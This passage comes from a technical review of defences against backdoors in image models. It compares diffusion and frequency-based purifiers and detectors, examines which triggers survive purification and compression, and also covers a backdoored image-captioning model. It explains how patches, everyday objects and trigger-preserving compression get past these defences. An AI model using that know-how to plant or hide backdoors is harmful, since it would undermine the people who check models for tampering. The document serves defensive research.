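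Even where the trigger failed, the model often did not recognise the picture. After DataElixir purified triggered images from CIFAR-10, the model assigned only 68.9% of them to their true class. This recovered accuracy is a useful check on the attack success rate (ASR), because the ASR also falls when a purifier ruins the image. The clearest example is ShrinkPad, an older defence that shrinks the image and pads the edges. Miah and Bi (2026) tested it on GTSRB in *Lite-BD*, and the average ASR fell from 88% to 17%, but clean accuracy was 8%.

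The defender can also compare pixels instead of predictions. *SampDetox* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) does this to decide where to purify. According to Yu and colleagues, it first applies weak noise and looks for visible triggers by measuring structural similarity, a score for how well local patterns in two images match. It then applies strong noise only where it finds them.

This comparison works even when the label doesn't change, but it can show only what the purifier has removed. In the linear model of the previous section, denoising removed 80% of a trigger at frequency 16 and 6% of one at frequency 2. Subtracting the purified image from the original would therefore recover most of the fine trigger but almost none of the smooth one.

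Yu and colleagues found a related problem with BDMAE, which looks for suspicious regions and repaints them with a neural network. By most measures, its output was closer to the submitted images than any other tested purifier's, yet the attack success rate averaged between 26% and 40% on their three data sets. When BDMAE failed to locate a trigger, it left the picture and the trigger almost unchanged.

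### Which triggers survive blurring and noise

Zero-shot image purification (ZIP), from 2023, purifies every image in full. "Zero-shot" means that it needs no examples from the task at hand. According to *BDFirewall* (2025), ZIP turns the image grey and blurs it to destroy the trigger, then uses a pre-trained diffusion model to restore the content. A year after ZIP, Yang and colleagues claimed in *SampDetox* that existing purifiers worked only against small triggers in the corners of images. They argued that adding more noise would not solve this because it also destroys the content, so their method uses noise of two strengths.

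In February 2026, Miah and Bi tested both methods and their own purifier, Lite-BD, against ten attacks. The table gives the ASR after purification for six of the attacks on CIFAR-10. Before purification, it was above 99% for all six.

| Trigger | ZIP | SampDetox | Lite-BD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of 6 by 6 pixels (BadNets) | 100% | 98.8% | 2.4% |
| Label-consistent attack | 100% | 93.8% | 0.0% |
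| Faint stripes (SIG) | 92.0% | 30.7% | 35.6% |
| Smooth trigger (LF) | 74.8% | 40.0% | 1.6% |
| Faint overlay (Blend) | 6.4% | 6.3% | 2.3% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 5.4% | 5.4% | 5.2% |

The smooth trigger survives blurring, as expected. The patch's survival is more surprising because it has sharp edges and is plainly visible, but its size seems to explain it. In Yu and colleagues' tests, a 2-by-2-pixel patch had an ASR of only 0.9% after ZIP and 1.0% after SampDetox. In *Beyond Small Patches*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) found that the ASR after ZIP rose from 5.6% for a 3-by-3-pixel patch to 39.1% for a 7-by-7 one. A blur that removes a tiny patch leaves a larger one as a visible block, and Miah and Bi suspect that the diffusion model then rebuilds it as part of the picture. *BadToken* (2025), which presents an attack on models that describe images in words, also names patches as the triggers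 that ZIP is least able to remove.

These results depend heavily on the set-up. For a blended trigger on photographs from ten ImageNet classes, Yu and colleagues measured an ASR of 4.6% after ZIP, while Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured 88.1%. The two tests may have used different trigger patterns and purifier settings, and neither group tried to explain the other's figure. A single test is not enough to conclude that ZIP does or does not remove a given type of trigger.

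*BDFirewall* attributes ZIP's failures to its uniform treatment of all triggers, and instead applies different treatments in turn, starting with the most visible triggers. Lite-BD also works in stages. Miah and Bi first tested ten simple distortions on 100 images, trying to undo each distortion afterwards. Shrinking and re-enlarging reduced the ASR most, ahead of blurring. Lite-BD therefore shrinks the image by a random factor and enlarges it with a super-resolution network, which is trained to add plausible detail to small pictures. Shrinking merges neighbouring pixels, which breaks up patterns that depend on exact pixel values, and the network fills in detail typical of natural images.

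Lite-BD then checks whether the model's prediction has changed. If it has, Lite-BD uses the purified image. If not, it splits the image's spectrum into bands, from coarse to fine, and removes one band at a time, checking the prediction after each removal. If removing any one of several bands changes the prediction, it removes the finest of them, which damages the content least. If no removal changes the prediction, Lite-BD classifies the image as clean and returns the original.

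The processing times suggest which stage removed which trigger. An image with the patch took 0.02 seconds on average, and one with the smooth trigger took 0.12, so most of the smooth triggers probably survived the resizing and were removed only when Lite-BD filtered out their frequency band. The defender can also use the band whose removal changes the prediction to locate the trigger roughly in the spectrum, which resizing alone would not allow.

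A trigger that survives both stages reaches the model in its original form. This may have happened with the faint stripes, which kept an ASR of 35.6%. When Miah and Bi used a different super-resolution network, the ASR fell to 1.1% for the stripes but rose from 2.3% to 16.4% for the faint overlay. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot tell which network to choose.

Clean images also go through the second stage, and each band that Lite-BD removes could change their prediction. Clean accuracy fell from 93.3% to 88.2% on CIFAR-10, and from 93.7% to 73.4% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothes. Lite-BD's main practical advantage is speed. It took about 0.05 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 1.7 for ZIP and 6.2 for SampDetox.

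### Finding the region that changes the prediction

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's method, TRIM (September 2026), looks for the part of the image that contains the trigger. A segmentation model divides the image into regions, and TRIM paints over each one in turn with content that fits its surroundings. If the prediction changes, TRIM treats the region as suspicious. It then repaints all the suspicious regions together and leaves the rest of the image unchanged.

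On the stop sign with the yellow square, painting over the square should change the prediction from "speed limit" back to "stop". On a clean stop sign, painting over the sky should not change the prediction, but painting over the sign will. TRIM therefore ignores any region that covers more than a quarter of the picture, because such a region is assumed to be the main object or the background. If the sign in a clean photograph is small or distant, it can fall below that limit, and TRIM could mistake it for a trigger.

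To save time, TRIM also stores a numerical description of each region it has tested. If a new region is similar enough to a stored one, TRIM reuses the earlier result instead of testing again. After 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, only about 10% of regions still needed repainting.

For five attacks on CIFAR-10, TRIM reduced the average ASR from 97.9% to 3.8%, but also lowered clean accuracy from 91.9% to 85.8%. On ImageNet photographs in ten classes, the average ASR fell from 78.5% to 5.1%. The 78.5% includes one attack that reached only 10.5% without any defence, which is about chance level. For the other four attacks, the average fell from 95.5% to 4.8%.

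Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report both the false-positive rate and clean accuracy for four further attacks. In three of them, the false-positive rate is larger than the loss of accuracy, as it should be. For example, TRIM flagged 2.9% of clean images and lost 1.9 points of accuracy with a trigger spread over several places, and flagged 6.2% and lost 5.4 points with a trigger made to look like natural content. With two triggers in one image, however, TRIM flagged 5.2% and lost 5.6 points, so the two figures may come from different test images.

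TRIM did worst against a trigger whose pattern differs in each image, which kept an ASR of 16.3%. Stored descriptions are less useful when the pattern never repeats, and such a pattern can also be harder to separate from the picture. TRIM may also miss the weaker of two triggers in one image if the stronger one can maintain the prediction by itself, because painting over the weaker one then changes nothing. All triggers in the main comparison were 3×3 pixels, which suits a method that searches for small regions. A smooth pattern across the whole picture would not fit inside any region TRIM is allowed to repaint, although painting over part of it might weaken it enough to change the prediction.

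### Comparing many purified copies

Object detectors find and name several things in one picture, so a backdoor can change an object's class, make a pedestrian disappear from the output, or add one who does not exist. In September 2026, Zeng, Duan and colleagues published *ODPure*, a purifier for such models. They noticed that different kinds of damage affect ordinary objects to a similar degree, while a trigger may withstand one kind and fail completely under another.

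ODPure makes 45 damaged copies of the image, using 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, noise, snow and JPEG compression, at three strengths. A diffusion-based model restores each copy, and the detector runs on all the restored copies. ODPure then groups boxes that have the same label and nearly the same position. It discards groups with fewer than about ten boxes as noise, which removes objects detected in only a few copies, and outputs the most confident box from each remaining group.

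Zeng, Duan and colleagues measured accuracy by mean average precision (mAP), which combines how well a detector finds, places and names objects. On COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, a backdoor that relabelled objects as people reduced one detector's mAP from 52.8% to 0.4%, with an ASR of 94.6%. ODPure brought the mAP back to 52.0% and cut the ASR to 1.5%. ZIP cut the ASR to a similar 2.8% but left the mAP at 30.6%, because blurring and restoring the scene removed fine detail needed to place the boxes. ODPure removed all invented objects but was less successful against backdoors that made objects disappear, where the ASR remained between 19% and 28%.

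These results are for a chessboard pattern, which has many sharp edges. Zeng, Duan and colleagues then tried to defeat their own method with a plain white patch. For invented objects, both patterns were 15 pixels square, and the ASR after purification was 0% for the chessboard and between 37% and 57% for the white patch. For relabelled objects, the white patch was about half as wide as the chessboard, but its ASR was still between 53% and 73%. They argue that a patch without texture loses little when the image is damaged, and that the restoration model then treats it as part of the scene. The white patch is not strictly smooth, because it has edges, but most of its energy is at low frequencies.

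A Poké Ball sticker survived purification less well than the white patch in most tests, probably because its fine detail was easier to destroy. The sticker was chosen because the restoration model might recognise it as a real object. Its attack success rate (ASR) after purification ranged from 7% to 46%, so looking like a real object helped the trigger, though less than having no texture.

### Rebuilding from a description

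A restoration model works only from the damaged image, which includes whatever remains of the trigger. SemPurify, which Yu and colleagues published in October 2026, also gives the model a description of the image's content. A separate tagging model lists what is in the submitted image and produces an embedding, a more detailed numerical description. SemPurify then blurs the image and passes it to a text-to-image diffusion model, which uses the tags and embedding to restore what the blur removed.

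This works only if the tagging model is free of the backdoor. In one example, the attacked classifier labelled a photograph of a church containing a trigger as a dog. The tags still included "church", "tower" and "sky", and none related to dogs. SemPurify also purifies every image, so it doesn't depend on detecting the trigger first.

SemPurify's main advantage over ZIP and SampDetox is in recovered accuracy. On CIFAR-10, ZIP, SampDetox and SemPurify all reduced the average ASR to below 3%, but the model correctly classified 72%, 74% and 85% of the purified triggered images respectively. On GTSRB, the figures were 75%, 47% and 86%. SemPurify was less effective against an overlay of a cartoon figure, which still had an ASR of 5.3% on GTSRB and 6.1% on Imagenette after purification. The method restores an image's meaningful content, so it may also restore some of the cartoon.

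### Stronger purification against image content

All these methods have settings that make purification stronger or weaker. Zhou and colleagues varied the amount of noise in DataElixir. The trigger survived when there was too little noise, while too much raised the false-positive rate and lowered clean accuracy. TRIM's equivalent setting is the maximum size of the region it may repaint. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured the remaining ASR and the share of clean images with visible artefacts at ten settings, six of which appear below.

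| Largest region, as a share of the picture | CIFAR-10: clean images with artefacts | CIFAR-10: ASR left | ImageNet: clean images with artefacts | ImageNet: ASR left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 7.5% | 0.6% | 10.5% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| 0.3 | 3.2% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 4.8% | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| 0.7 | 4.2% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 8.3% |
| 1.0 | 5.0% | 8.5% | 4.5% | 10.6% |

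As the limit on how much of the picture TRIM may repaint is raised, the artefacts increase steadily, but the ASR falls and then rises again. A low limit prevents TRIM from repainting some of the regions that contain the trigger. Raising the limit beyond about 0.3 did not improve security, and Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy do not explain why the ASR rises again. They set the limit at 0.25 for all their other experiments.

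In ODPure, a restoration model recovered most of the accuracy lost to blurring without bringing the trigger back. For a detector with a backdoor that hides objects, blurring alone reduced the ASR on COCO from 99.9% to 34.5% and left an mAP of 42.8%. Restoration raised the mAP to 51.5%, close to the 52.4% before purification, and the ASR fell slightly further, to 30.0%. (One passage gives the starting mAP as 78.3%, which does not match the results table for the same detector.)

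Yu and colleagues' results for the cartoon overlay on Imagenette show the opposite risk. When the diffusion model received only the tags, the ASR was 0.3%, but clean accuracy was 56.8%, because a list of words leaves most of the image's details unspecified. With only the embedding, clean accuracy was 73.4% and the ASR was 7.0%. The embedding comes from the triggered image, so a restoration that follows that image more closely can reproduce more of the trigger. Adding the tags to the embedding raised clean accuracy to 79.4% but lowered the ASR only slightly, to 6.1%.

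The choice of diffusion model also affects how well purification preserves image content. When Zhou and colleagues purified CIFAR-10 with a model trained only on faces, the ASR stayed below 1.5% in all five attacks, but clean accuracy fell to about 90% because the model was less able to reconstruct objects such as frogs and lorries.

The next table compares the three 2026 purifiers for image classifiers, based on their developers' own tests. The Lite-BD figures are for the same version as in the earlier table.

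| Purifier | Data set | Attacks | Average ASR, before and after | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite-BD | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 99.9% → 7.2% | 93.3% → 88.2% |
| Lite-BD | GTSRB | 10 | 87.6% → 20.0% | 93.3% → 82.6% |
| TRIM | CIFAR-10 | 5 | 97.9% → 3.8% | 91.9% → 85.8% |
| TRIM | ImageNet, ten classes | 5 | 78.5% → 5.1% | 81.6% → 76.8% |
| SemPurify | CIFAR-10 | 5 | 99.9% → 1.2% | 89.4% → 86.3% |
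| SemPurify | GTSRB | 5 | 99.8% → 2.4% | 98.1% → 90.8% |
| SemPurify | Imagenette | 5 | 89.9% → 3.2% | 86.2% → 83.7% |

Purifying test images lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 11 points in these tests, whereas DataElixir did not lower it when cleaning a training set, where it could leave most images unchanged. The rows can't be ranked against each other because each group chose its own attacks and trigger sizes. The averages also combine very different results for individual triggers. On GTSRB, Lite-BD's average of 20.0% includes 0% for the smooth trigger and 54.4% for the patch, the reverse of what a defender would expect from denoising theory alone.

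## Triggers reported to survive purification

Most evidence that triggers survive purification comes from researchers who are proposing an attack. They choose and run the purifier themselves, and a weakly tuned purifier makes their attack look better. How much a result proves depends on how strongly they purified the images, whether a defender could have purified harder without ruining them, whether they were training or test images, and whether a generative model rebuilt them or a filter only smoothed them.

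### A trigger added during generation

The latent trigger that Xiang and colleagues proposed in February 2026 has the strongest evidence of surviving a diffusion-based defence. They tested DataElixir on three data sets with only 100 original images per class. It reduced the ASR by similar amounts in all three, from 98.3% to 78.3% on a subset of CIFAR-10, from 72.4% to 51.2% on photographs from ten ImageNet classes, and from 97.6% to 81.5% on photographs of faces in eight classes.

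The paper does not report the attack success rate without a trigger, but it should be no higher than about 10% to 13%, the share of test images that belong to any one class. The older attacks re-run on the CIFAR-10 subset scored between 3% and 13%, about what an ineffective trigger would score. By that standard, the latent trigger clearly still worked after purification.

The attacker needed to poison at most 2% of the training set. A generator made four new images from each original, so a training set with ten classes held 5,000 images, 500 of them in the attacker's class. The reported poison rate of 20% within that class gives 100 poisoned images, while the published algorithm, which alters each generated image in the class with a probability of 20%, gives about 80. Zhou and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training set when they developed DataElixir. DataElixir identifies the attacker's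 class partly by its number of suspicious images, so a low poison rate makes the class harder to identify.

### What the DataElixir test measured

Xiang and colleagues used DataElixir to purify the training set but not the triggered test images. An ASR of 78% therefore means the network still learned the backdoor, but it doesn't show whether a purified test image would still activate it.

The trigger may also have avoided purification rather than survived it. A correctly labelled image can pass DataElixir's label test even if the diffusion model removes every trace of the trigger from the regenerated copy, and DataElixir then returns the original to the training set with the trigger intact.

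We cannot tell from the published figures which of these two cases occurred, because Xiang and colleagues do not report how many poisoned images DataElixir flagged. The ASR fell by 16 to 21 points, which suggests that DataElixir replaced some of the poisoned images. A defender could find out by regenerating every training image, flagged or not, and training a new network on the results. An ASR that stayed near 78% would mean that the trigger survived the diffusion model, while a fall to chance would mean that DataElixir's rule for choosing images was the weakness.

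Another possible explanation is that the trigger acts partly as an adversarial example, which would cause errors even in a model trained without poison. Xiang and colleagues adjusted the trigger using a separate classifier, so that this classifier would assign triggered images to the attacker's class. Purifying the training set cannot reduce this part of the effect, which could be measured by testing a model trained without poison on the same triggered images.

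One of their measurements suggests that this effect is small. They added the trigger to ImageNet pictures that really belonged to the attacker's class and ran them through a clean model. Its average confidence in the correct class was only 0.38. If the trigger pushed every image strongly towards that class, the figure should have been close to 1.

The test also lacks a comparison with any other attack. DataElixir did well in its developers' tests, but nobody has shown that it works equally well on a training set of 5,000 partly generated images. If a simple patch also kept a high ASR there, the result would be due more to the data set than to the latent trigger. Xiang and colleagues give neither the purifier's settings nor the clean accuracy after purification, so a reader cannot tell whether the defender could have added more noise without losing too much accuracy.

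The conditions also favoured the attacker because the separate classifier had the same architecture as the network under attack. When Xiang and colleagues attacked three other architectures on the CIFAR-10 subset, the ASR was between 74% and 85% with no defence. Changing the architecture thus lowered the ASR about as much as DataElixir did, although on the other two data sets some networks were just as vulnerable as the original one. They did not test a different architecture in combination with purification.

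### Patches, watermarks and logos

The 2025 *BadToken* experiments test regeneration more directly, because they purify every test image with ZIP, which blurs the image and restores it with a diffusion model. The attacker supplies a finished model that describes images in words. A trigger makes the model either swap one word in its description, such as "dog" for "cat", or add an unwanted sentence. The ASR is the share of 100 triggered images whose description changes as the attacker intended.

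After ZIP, a patch still caused the word swap in 66% of images and the added sentence in all 100. Without a trigger, the same models made these changes in 2% and 1% of purified images. A watermark and a small logo were weaker after purification, with attack success rates between 22% and 39%, but still far above the no-trigger rates of 0% to 4%.

The paper's results do not support its listing of faint noise as another trigger that withstands ZIP. After purification, the model swapped the word in 71% of images with the noise trigger and 73% of images without it. For the added sentence, the rates were 35% and 37%. This backdoor was unreliable even before purification, when the model swapped the word in 56% of clean images. The paper's average ASR after purification still includes the noise trigger. That average is 49.5% for swapped words and 51.8% for added sentences, compared with 42% and 57%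 when the noise trigger is excluded.

The patch may have done better at adding a sentence because the model only has to detect the trigger, whereas swapping "dog" for "cat" also requires it to recognise the dog in the purified picture. Smaller differences between the triggers mean little because, with 100 images, chance alone can move a rate near 50% by about ten points in either direction.

A defender could probably have purified the images more strongly. The paper does not state how strongly ZIP blurred them, but it reports a score for how much the model's descriptions of clean pictures overlap in wording with reference descriptions. After purification, this score fell from 30.8 to 29.0 for the word-swapping model with the patch trigger, and from 31.6 to 30.7 for the one with the logo. Such a score can miss a lost detail, but drops this small suggest that the purified pictures kept most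 of their content.

Stronger blurring might not remove the patch. A patch also withstood ZIP in Miah and Bi's tests, so more than one research group has found this resistance, and in more than one type of model. Most of the patch remains in the purified examples from the *BadToken* experiments. This trigger survives because the diffusion model restores it along with the rest of the picture, and anyone who looks at the purified image might see it.

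In *Robust Watermarks Meet Backdoored Models*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026) claim similar resistance for a trigger that hides watermarks from a detection program. Their attack success rate counts missed watermarks, so it cannot be compared with rates of misclassification.

### Ordinary objects as triggers

A trigger is harder to remove when it is an object that belongs in the scene, because a purifier is supposed to keep a picture's content. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*, used generative image editing to add such objects, including a red flower or a harness in photographs of dogs, and nuts or a strawberry in photographs of food. The object looks different in every picture, so the network has to learn to recognize a kind of object rather than a fixed pattern of pixels.

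When test images were blurred, compressed as JPEG files or given added noise, the red flower trigger kept a higher overall attack success rate than eight older triggers. Compression and noise stopped nearly all the invisible triggers, and heavy blurring also stopped some of the visible ones. These results apply only to filtering, because none of the treatments rebuilds the image with a generative model.

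The noise was also weak for a purifier. Its highest standard deviation was 28, or σ = 0.11 if pixel values run from 0 to 255, as is usual. Even at more than twice that level, an ideal observer can distinguish a faint trigger from the clean original almost perfectly. So the invisible triggers probably failed while most of the information about them was still in the image, and a network trained on equally noisy images might still recognize them.

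Wang and colleagues also printed triggered test images and photographed the prints with a phone. They had poisoned 5% of the training set. On dogs, the attack success rate (ASR) of the red flower was 95.7% for the digital images and 97.6% for the photographed prints. The ASR fell from 99.6% to 0% for a black-and-white patch, and from 97.3% to 26.2% for a faint overlay of a cartoon cat. The model recognised the correct breed in 81% of the photographed prints with the patch, so printing and photographing the images had removed the trigger's effect without destroying their content.

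These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 42 prints, and those for food with a sample of 30. The ASR of 97.6% would then mean the attack worked on 41 of 42 pictures. That sample is large enough to show a difference between the flower and the patch, but too small to show that printing made the flower more effective. Printing also reduced clean accuracy more for the food pictures. With nuts as the trigger, clean accuracy was 84% on the digital test set and 67% on the prints, while the ASR stayed at about 93%.

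A patch trigger can still work after someone prints and photographs it. Wang and colleagues used a chessboard patch to make object detectors miss objects. With one detector, the ASR fell from 94.7% before printing to 80.3% afterwards. With another, it fell from 49.3% to 0%, even though the processing and the poison rate were the same. With a lemon as the trigger, the ASRs after printing were 98.7% and 59.2%.

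They then tested the classifiers on 100 photographs of scenes containing the real object. Some came from social media, so nobody had edited a trigger into them. At a poison rate of 5%, the flower, the harness, the nuts and the strawberry each had an ASR between 60% and 65%. The flower's ASR rose to 89% at a poison rate of 30%. The gap between photographed prints and real flowers suggests that the network had learned some features of the edited flowers that real ones lack.

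The social media photographs also show why purification is poorly suited to this kind of attack. A harness on a dog is ordinary content to every model except the backdoored one, so a purifier that preserves content should leave it in place. SemPurify could even restore the flower because its tagging model had listed it. TRIM has a better chance because it tests one region at a time. It might find a small flower beside the dog, but a harness can be difficult to repaint without damaging the animal underneath. These expectations rest on how the purifiers work, since Wang and colleagues did not test any such method.

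### Compression before training

JPEG compression filters most photographs, even when no one is trying to defend a model. Li, Chen and Chen (2026) point out in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* that most attack studies ignore this step. These studies add a trigger to an array of pixels and train on that array directly. Real data sets are usually distributed as compressed files, and compression discards detail that viewers are unlikely to notice.

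Li, Chen and Chen found that many invisible triggers stopped working once the training images were compressed, and that stronger compression reduced the attack success rate further. In a separate test, they removed the high frequencies from triggered test images, and the success rate again fell sharply. This is because these triggers depend on faint, fine detail, which is hard to see but is also the first thing compression discards. Li, Chen and Chen consider clean-label triggers particularly vulnerable because these are often tiny high-frequency changes.

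This agrees with the theory that denoising removes fine triggers more easily than coarse ones. It also means some published ASRs overstate how well the attacks work in practice. An invisible trigger with an ASR near 100% on uncompressed pixels may be much less effective after someone saves the training set as JPEGs.

Some earlier attacks use compression artifacts as the trigger. They compress only the poisoned images, so the network can learn to tell them from the clean ones. Li, Chen and Chen note that this difference largely disappears when every image in the data set is compressed the same way.

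The same study describes two ways to make a backdoor work again. Both assume that the attacker controls the program that compresses the data set and that the victim opens the files with standard software. The first method keeps more of the detail that an existing trigger depends on in the compressed file. The second varies how much detail remains across the picture and uses that variation as the trigger. The visible image and the file size are supposed to remain normal.

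These triggers survive a compression step that the attacker has shaped to preserve them. This is a realistic danger for someone who downloads a data set from a stranger, but it is not evidence that the triggers would survive a defender's purifier. If defenders compressed the images again with their own settings, that should weaken an old trigger that relies on fine detail, as ordinary compression does. It might also even out the differences in detail that make up the new trigger, but only if the compression were strong enough to affect the well-preserved parts.

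Part of the study concerns learned compression, which usually uses variational autoencoders like those Zhao and colleagues considered for removing watermarks. This makes it more similar to regeneration than JPEG is, but it is designed to reproduce the submitted picture within a limited file size. A diffusion purifier adds noise first and has to generate more of the detail.

A fine-grained trigger that survives compression because the attacker protected it still contains the high frequencies that a frequency-domain detector measures. Surviving compression therefore doesn't show that a trigger is smooth.

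### Reported rates before and after processing

The table gives the main ASRs for the latent trigger, the image-captioning model and the printed photographs. Only DataElixir and ZIP use a generative model. In the printing rows, the first ASR comes from the full digital test set and the second from the small sample of prints.

| Trigger and task | Processing | Images processed | ASR before | ASR after |
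|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent trigger, CIFAR-10 subset | DataElixir | Training | 98.3% | 78.3% |
| Latent trigger, ten ImageNet classes | DataElixir | Training | 72.4% | 51.2% |
| Latent trigger, faces | DataElixir | Training | 97.6% | 81.5% |
| Patch, swapped word | ZIP | Test | 99% | 66% |
| Patch, added sentence | ZIP | Test | 100% | 100% |
| Watermark, swapped word | ZIP | Test | 94% | 39% |
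| Watermark, added sentence | ZIP | Test | 96% | 37% |
| Logo, swapped word | ZIP | Test | 98% | 22% |
| Logo, added sentence | ZIP | Test | 100% | 35% |
| Red flower, dog breeds | Printing and photographing | Test | 95.7% | 97.6% |
| Nuts, food | Printing and photographing | Test | 93.9% | 93.3% |
| Patch, dog breeds | Printing and photographing | Test | 99.6% | 0% |
| Faint overlay, dog breeds | Printing and photographing | Test | 97.3% | 26.2% |

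## Frequency detectors on ordinary triggers

Frequency-domain detectors should most easily catch patch and watermark triggers, which ZIP often failed to remove. In 2021, Zeng and colleagues compared the average spectra of clean and triggered images for eight common triggers. The triggered images had extra high-frequency content in every case.

### Why ordinary triggers add fine detail

A patch changes a few pixels a lot and leaves their neighbours unchanged. Coarse waves cannot rise and fall within a few pixels, so the change has to contain fine ones. The DCT is linear, so the spectrum of the patched image is the spectrum of the original plus the spectrum of the change. In the row of four pixels used earlier (100, 110, 120, 130), turning the last pixel white (255) raises the coefficient for average brightness by 27%, from 230 to 292.5. The finest coefficient grows about 22-fold in magnitude,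 from 1.6 to 35.4.

A watermark covers more of the picture, but it also adds sharp changes because its strokes are largely unrelated to the surrounding pixels. The two optimised "invisible" triggers in the comparison are also fine-grained. One spreads a tiny, noise-like perturbation over the whole image, and the other alters only a few pixels.

Faint overlays are a less clear case. Blending two ordinary photographs need not make neighbouring pixels differ more, although Zeng and colleagues argue that blending any two unrelated pictures does. If both photographs have the typical natural spectrum and vary independently, a blend with α = 0.1 has 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the usual power at every frequency apart from the average brightness. It therefore has less contrast than a single photograph but no larger share of fine detail. The trace they found probably comes from the hard outlines of their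 overlay, a Hello Kitty cartoon. A soft photograph might leave much less of a trace.

The last trigger was a facial feature, such as a smile, added by a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older type of image generator. A GAN builds a picture by enlarging a small grid several times. Each enlargement fills in new pixels by a fixed rule, which leaves a regular fine pattern. This pattern comes from the editing tool, not the smile, so a detector should flag a harmless GAN-edited portrait just as readily. If a person could activate the backdoor by really smiling, the detector would have no such pattern to find.

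These comparisons used averages over 10,000 images from CIFAR-10 and 1,000 from PubFig, a collection of photographs of public figures. *LADDER* (2024), which proposes a low-frequency attack, averaged the spectra of 1,000 test images and found clear anomalies for the other attacks it examined. Averaging cancels out most of the differences between pictures, so a trace that is obvious in the average may be too weak to identify a single triggered image. Checking whether it can requires a test on individual images.

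### A detector trained on random alterations

The detector that Zeng and colleagues built is a small neural network that receives the DCT of one image and classifies it as clean or triggered. The defender needs clean images to train it but no examples of real triggers. Half of the training set consists of clean images, and the other half of clean images that the defender has altered at random in one of five ways:

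- a white rectangle of random size and position
- a rectangle of random size, position and colour
- random noise
- a shadow of random shape
- a faint blend with another image from the same data set

For CIFAR-10, the detector's training set had 100,000 images. The test set had 20,000, half clean and half with a trigger that did not occur in training. A second detector, trained the same way on raw pixels, served as a comparison.

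| Trigger on CIFAR-10 | Detection rate, DCT | Detection rate, pixels |
|---|---|---|
| White square (BadNets) | 90.50% | 1.38% |
| Watermark (Troj-WM) | 99.99% | 72.19% |
| Square pattern (Troj-SQ) | 99.82% | 12.59% |
| Patch from a natural image | 99.61% | 10.24% |
| Faint cartoon overlay (Blend) | 96.30% | 30.90% |
| Invisible, whole image | 99.99% | 56.46% |
| Invisible, few pixels | 100% | 0% |

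The DCT detector's detection rate averaged 98.5% across these seven triggers, the same seven on GTSRB, and six on PubFig. The DCT neither adds nor removes information, so the pixel detector had the same evidence. A small network apparently finds that evidence much more easily when the fine patterns are already separated from the coarse ones.

The test triggers were new to the detector but similar to its training data. A white square is close to a random white rectangle, and the cartoon overlay is close to a random blend. Zeng and colleagues say they chose the training alterations because they follow the same general methods as the attacks. The 98.5% result shows that the detector can recognise new examples of familiar kinds of change, but not that it can recognise every kind of trigger.

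The choice of network also depended on the attacks. On CIFAR-10, a network with five convolutional layers caught 77% of images with the white square, while the final version with six caught 90.5%. Their accuracy on the training data was almost the same, at 98.58% and 98.64%, so a defender with no triggered images to test on would have had little reason to add the sixth layer. Larger images have more high-frequency coefficients and are easier to classify. Above a width of about 160 pixels, even a linear classifier was good enough.

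### The false-positive rates behind the accuracies

The paper gives accuracy and detection rate but not the false-positive rate. Half of each test set was clean, so the formula F = 1 + D − 2A from the first section supplies the missing figure. For the watermark on CIFAR-10, the detection rate D was 99.99% and the accuracy A was 98.85%, which gives

F = 1 + 0.9999 − 2 × 0.9885 = 0.0229

or about 2.3%. The other six triggers on CIFAR-10 give the same result to within a tenth of a point. They should, because the false-positive rate depends only on the clean images.

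The pixel detector's false-positive rate on CIFAR-10 is about 1.9%, so the DCT detector did not get its higher detection rates by flagging everything. With the white square, the pixel detector did slightly worse than chance, flagging a smaller share of triggered images than of clean ones. Its detection rates on PubFig were higher, between 68% and 92%, but it also flagged about 67% of clean images there.

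On GTSRB, the DCT detector caught every image with the watermark trigger, but its overall accuracy was 93.96%, so it flagged about 12% of clean traffic signs. In a large collection, that would mean many false alarms. On PubFig, it flagged only about 1.4% of clean images for five of the six triggers.

The exception on PubFig is the GAN trigger, whose figures also imply 12%. The reason is unclear. That test may have used different clean pictures, or the table may contain a mistake, since the same pair of figures (93.96% and 100%) appears for two triggers on GTSRB.

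### Moving the detector to other pictures

A defender may not have tens of thousands of clean images of the right kind. Zeng and colleagues therefore trained the detector on one data set and tested it on another. They also tried tuning it on 100 clean images from the new data set and 100 randomly altered ones. The false-positive rates below again follow from the watermark figures. TSRD is a small collection of Chinese traffic signs.

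| Trained on | Tested on | Tuned | Watermark detected | Blend detected | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | GTSRB | no | 100% | 99.4% | 12% |
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | no | 99.99% | 96.2% | 63% |
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | yes | 100% | 45.7% | 17% |
| GTSRB | TSRD | no | 100% | 88.9% | 71% |
| GTSRB | TSRD | yes | 100% | 98.9% | 33% |
| CIFAR-10 | TSRD | no | 100% | 86.4% | 76% |
| CIFAR-10 | TSRD | yes | 99.0% | 92.0% | 25% |
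| Both | TSRD | no | 100% | 89.7% | 61% |
| Both | TSRD | yes | 99.8% | 98.5% | 29% |

Without tuning, the detection rates stay high, but the detector flags most clean images too. A detector trained on CIFAR-10 has learned how much fine detail is normal in pictures of animals and vehicles. Traffic signs have hard edges and lettering, and the detector probably treats much of this detail as an alteration. The trace of the trigger carries over from one data set to another, as Zeng and colleagues claim, but the amount of fine detail that is normal in a clean image varies between data sets.

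Tuning the detector on 100 local images reduces its false-positive rate on GTSRB from 63% to 17%, not far above the 12% of a detector trained on GTSRB itself. On TSRD, the detector still flags a quarter to a third of clean images after tuning. Training on both data sets lowered the false-positive rate before tuning but not clearly afterwards, so the 100 local images matter more than the size of the original training set. Those images have to be clean, and a defender who suspects the whole collection may struggle to find them.

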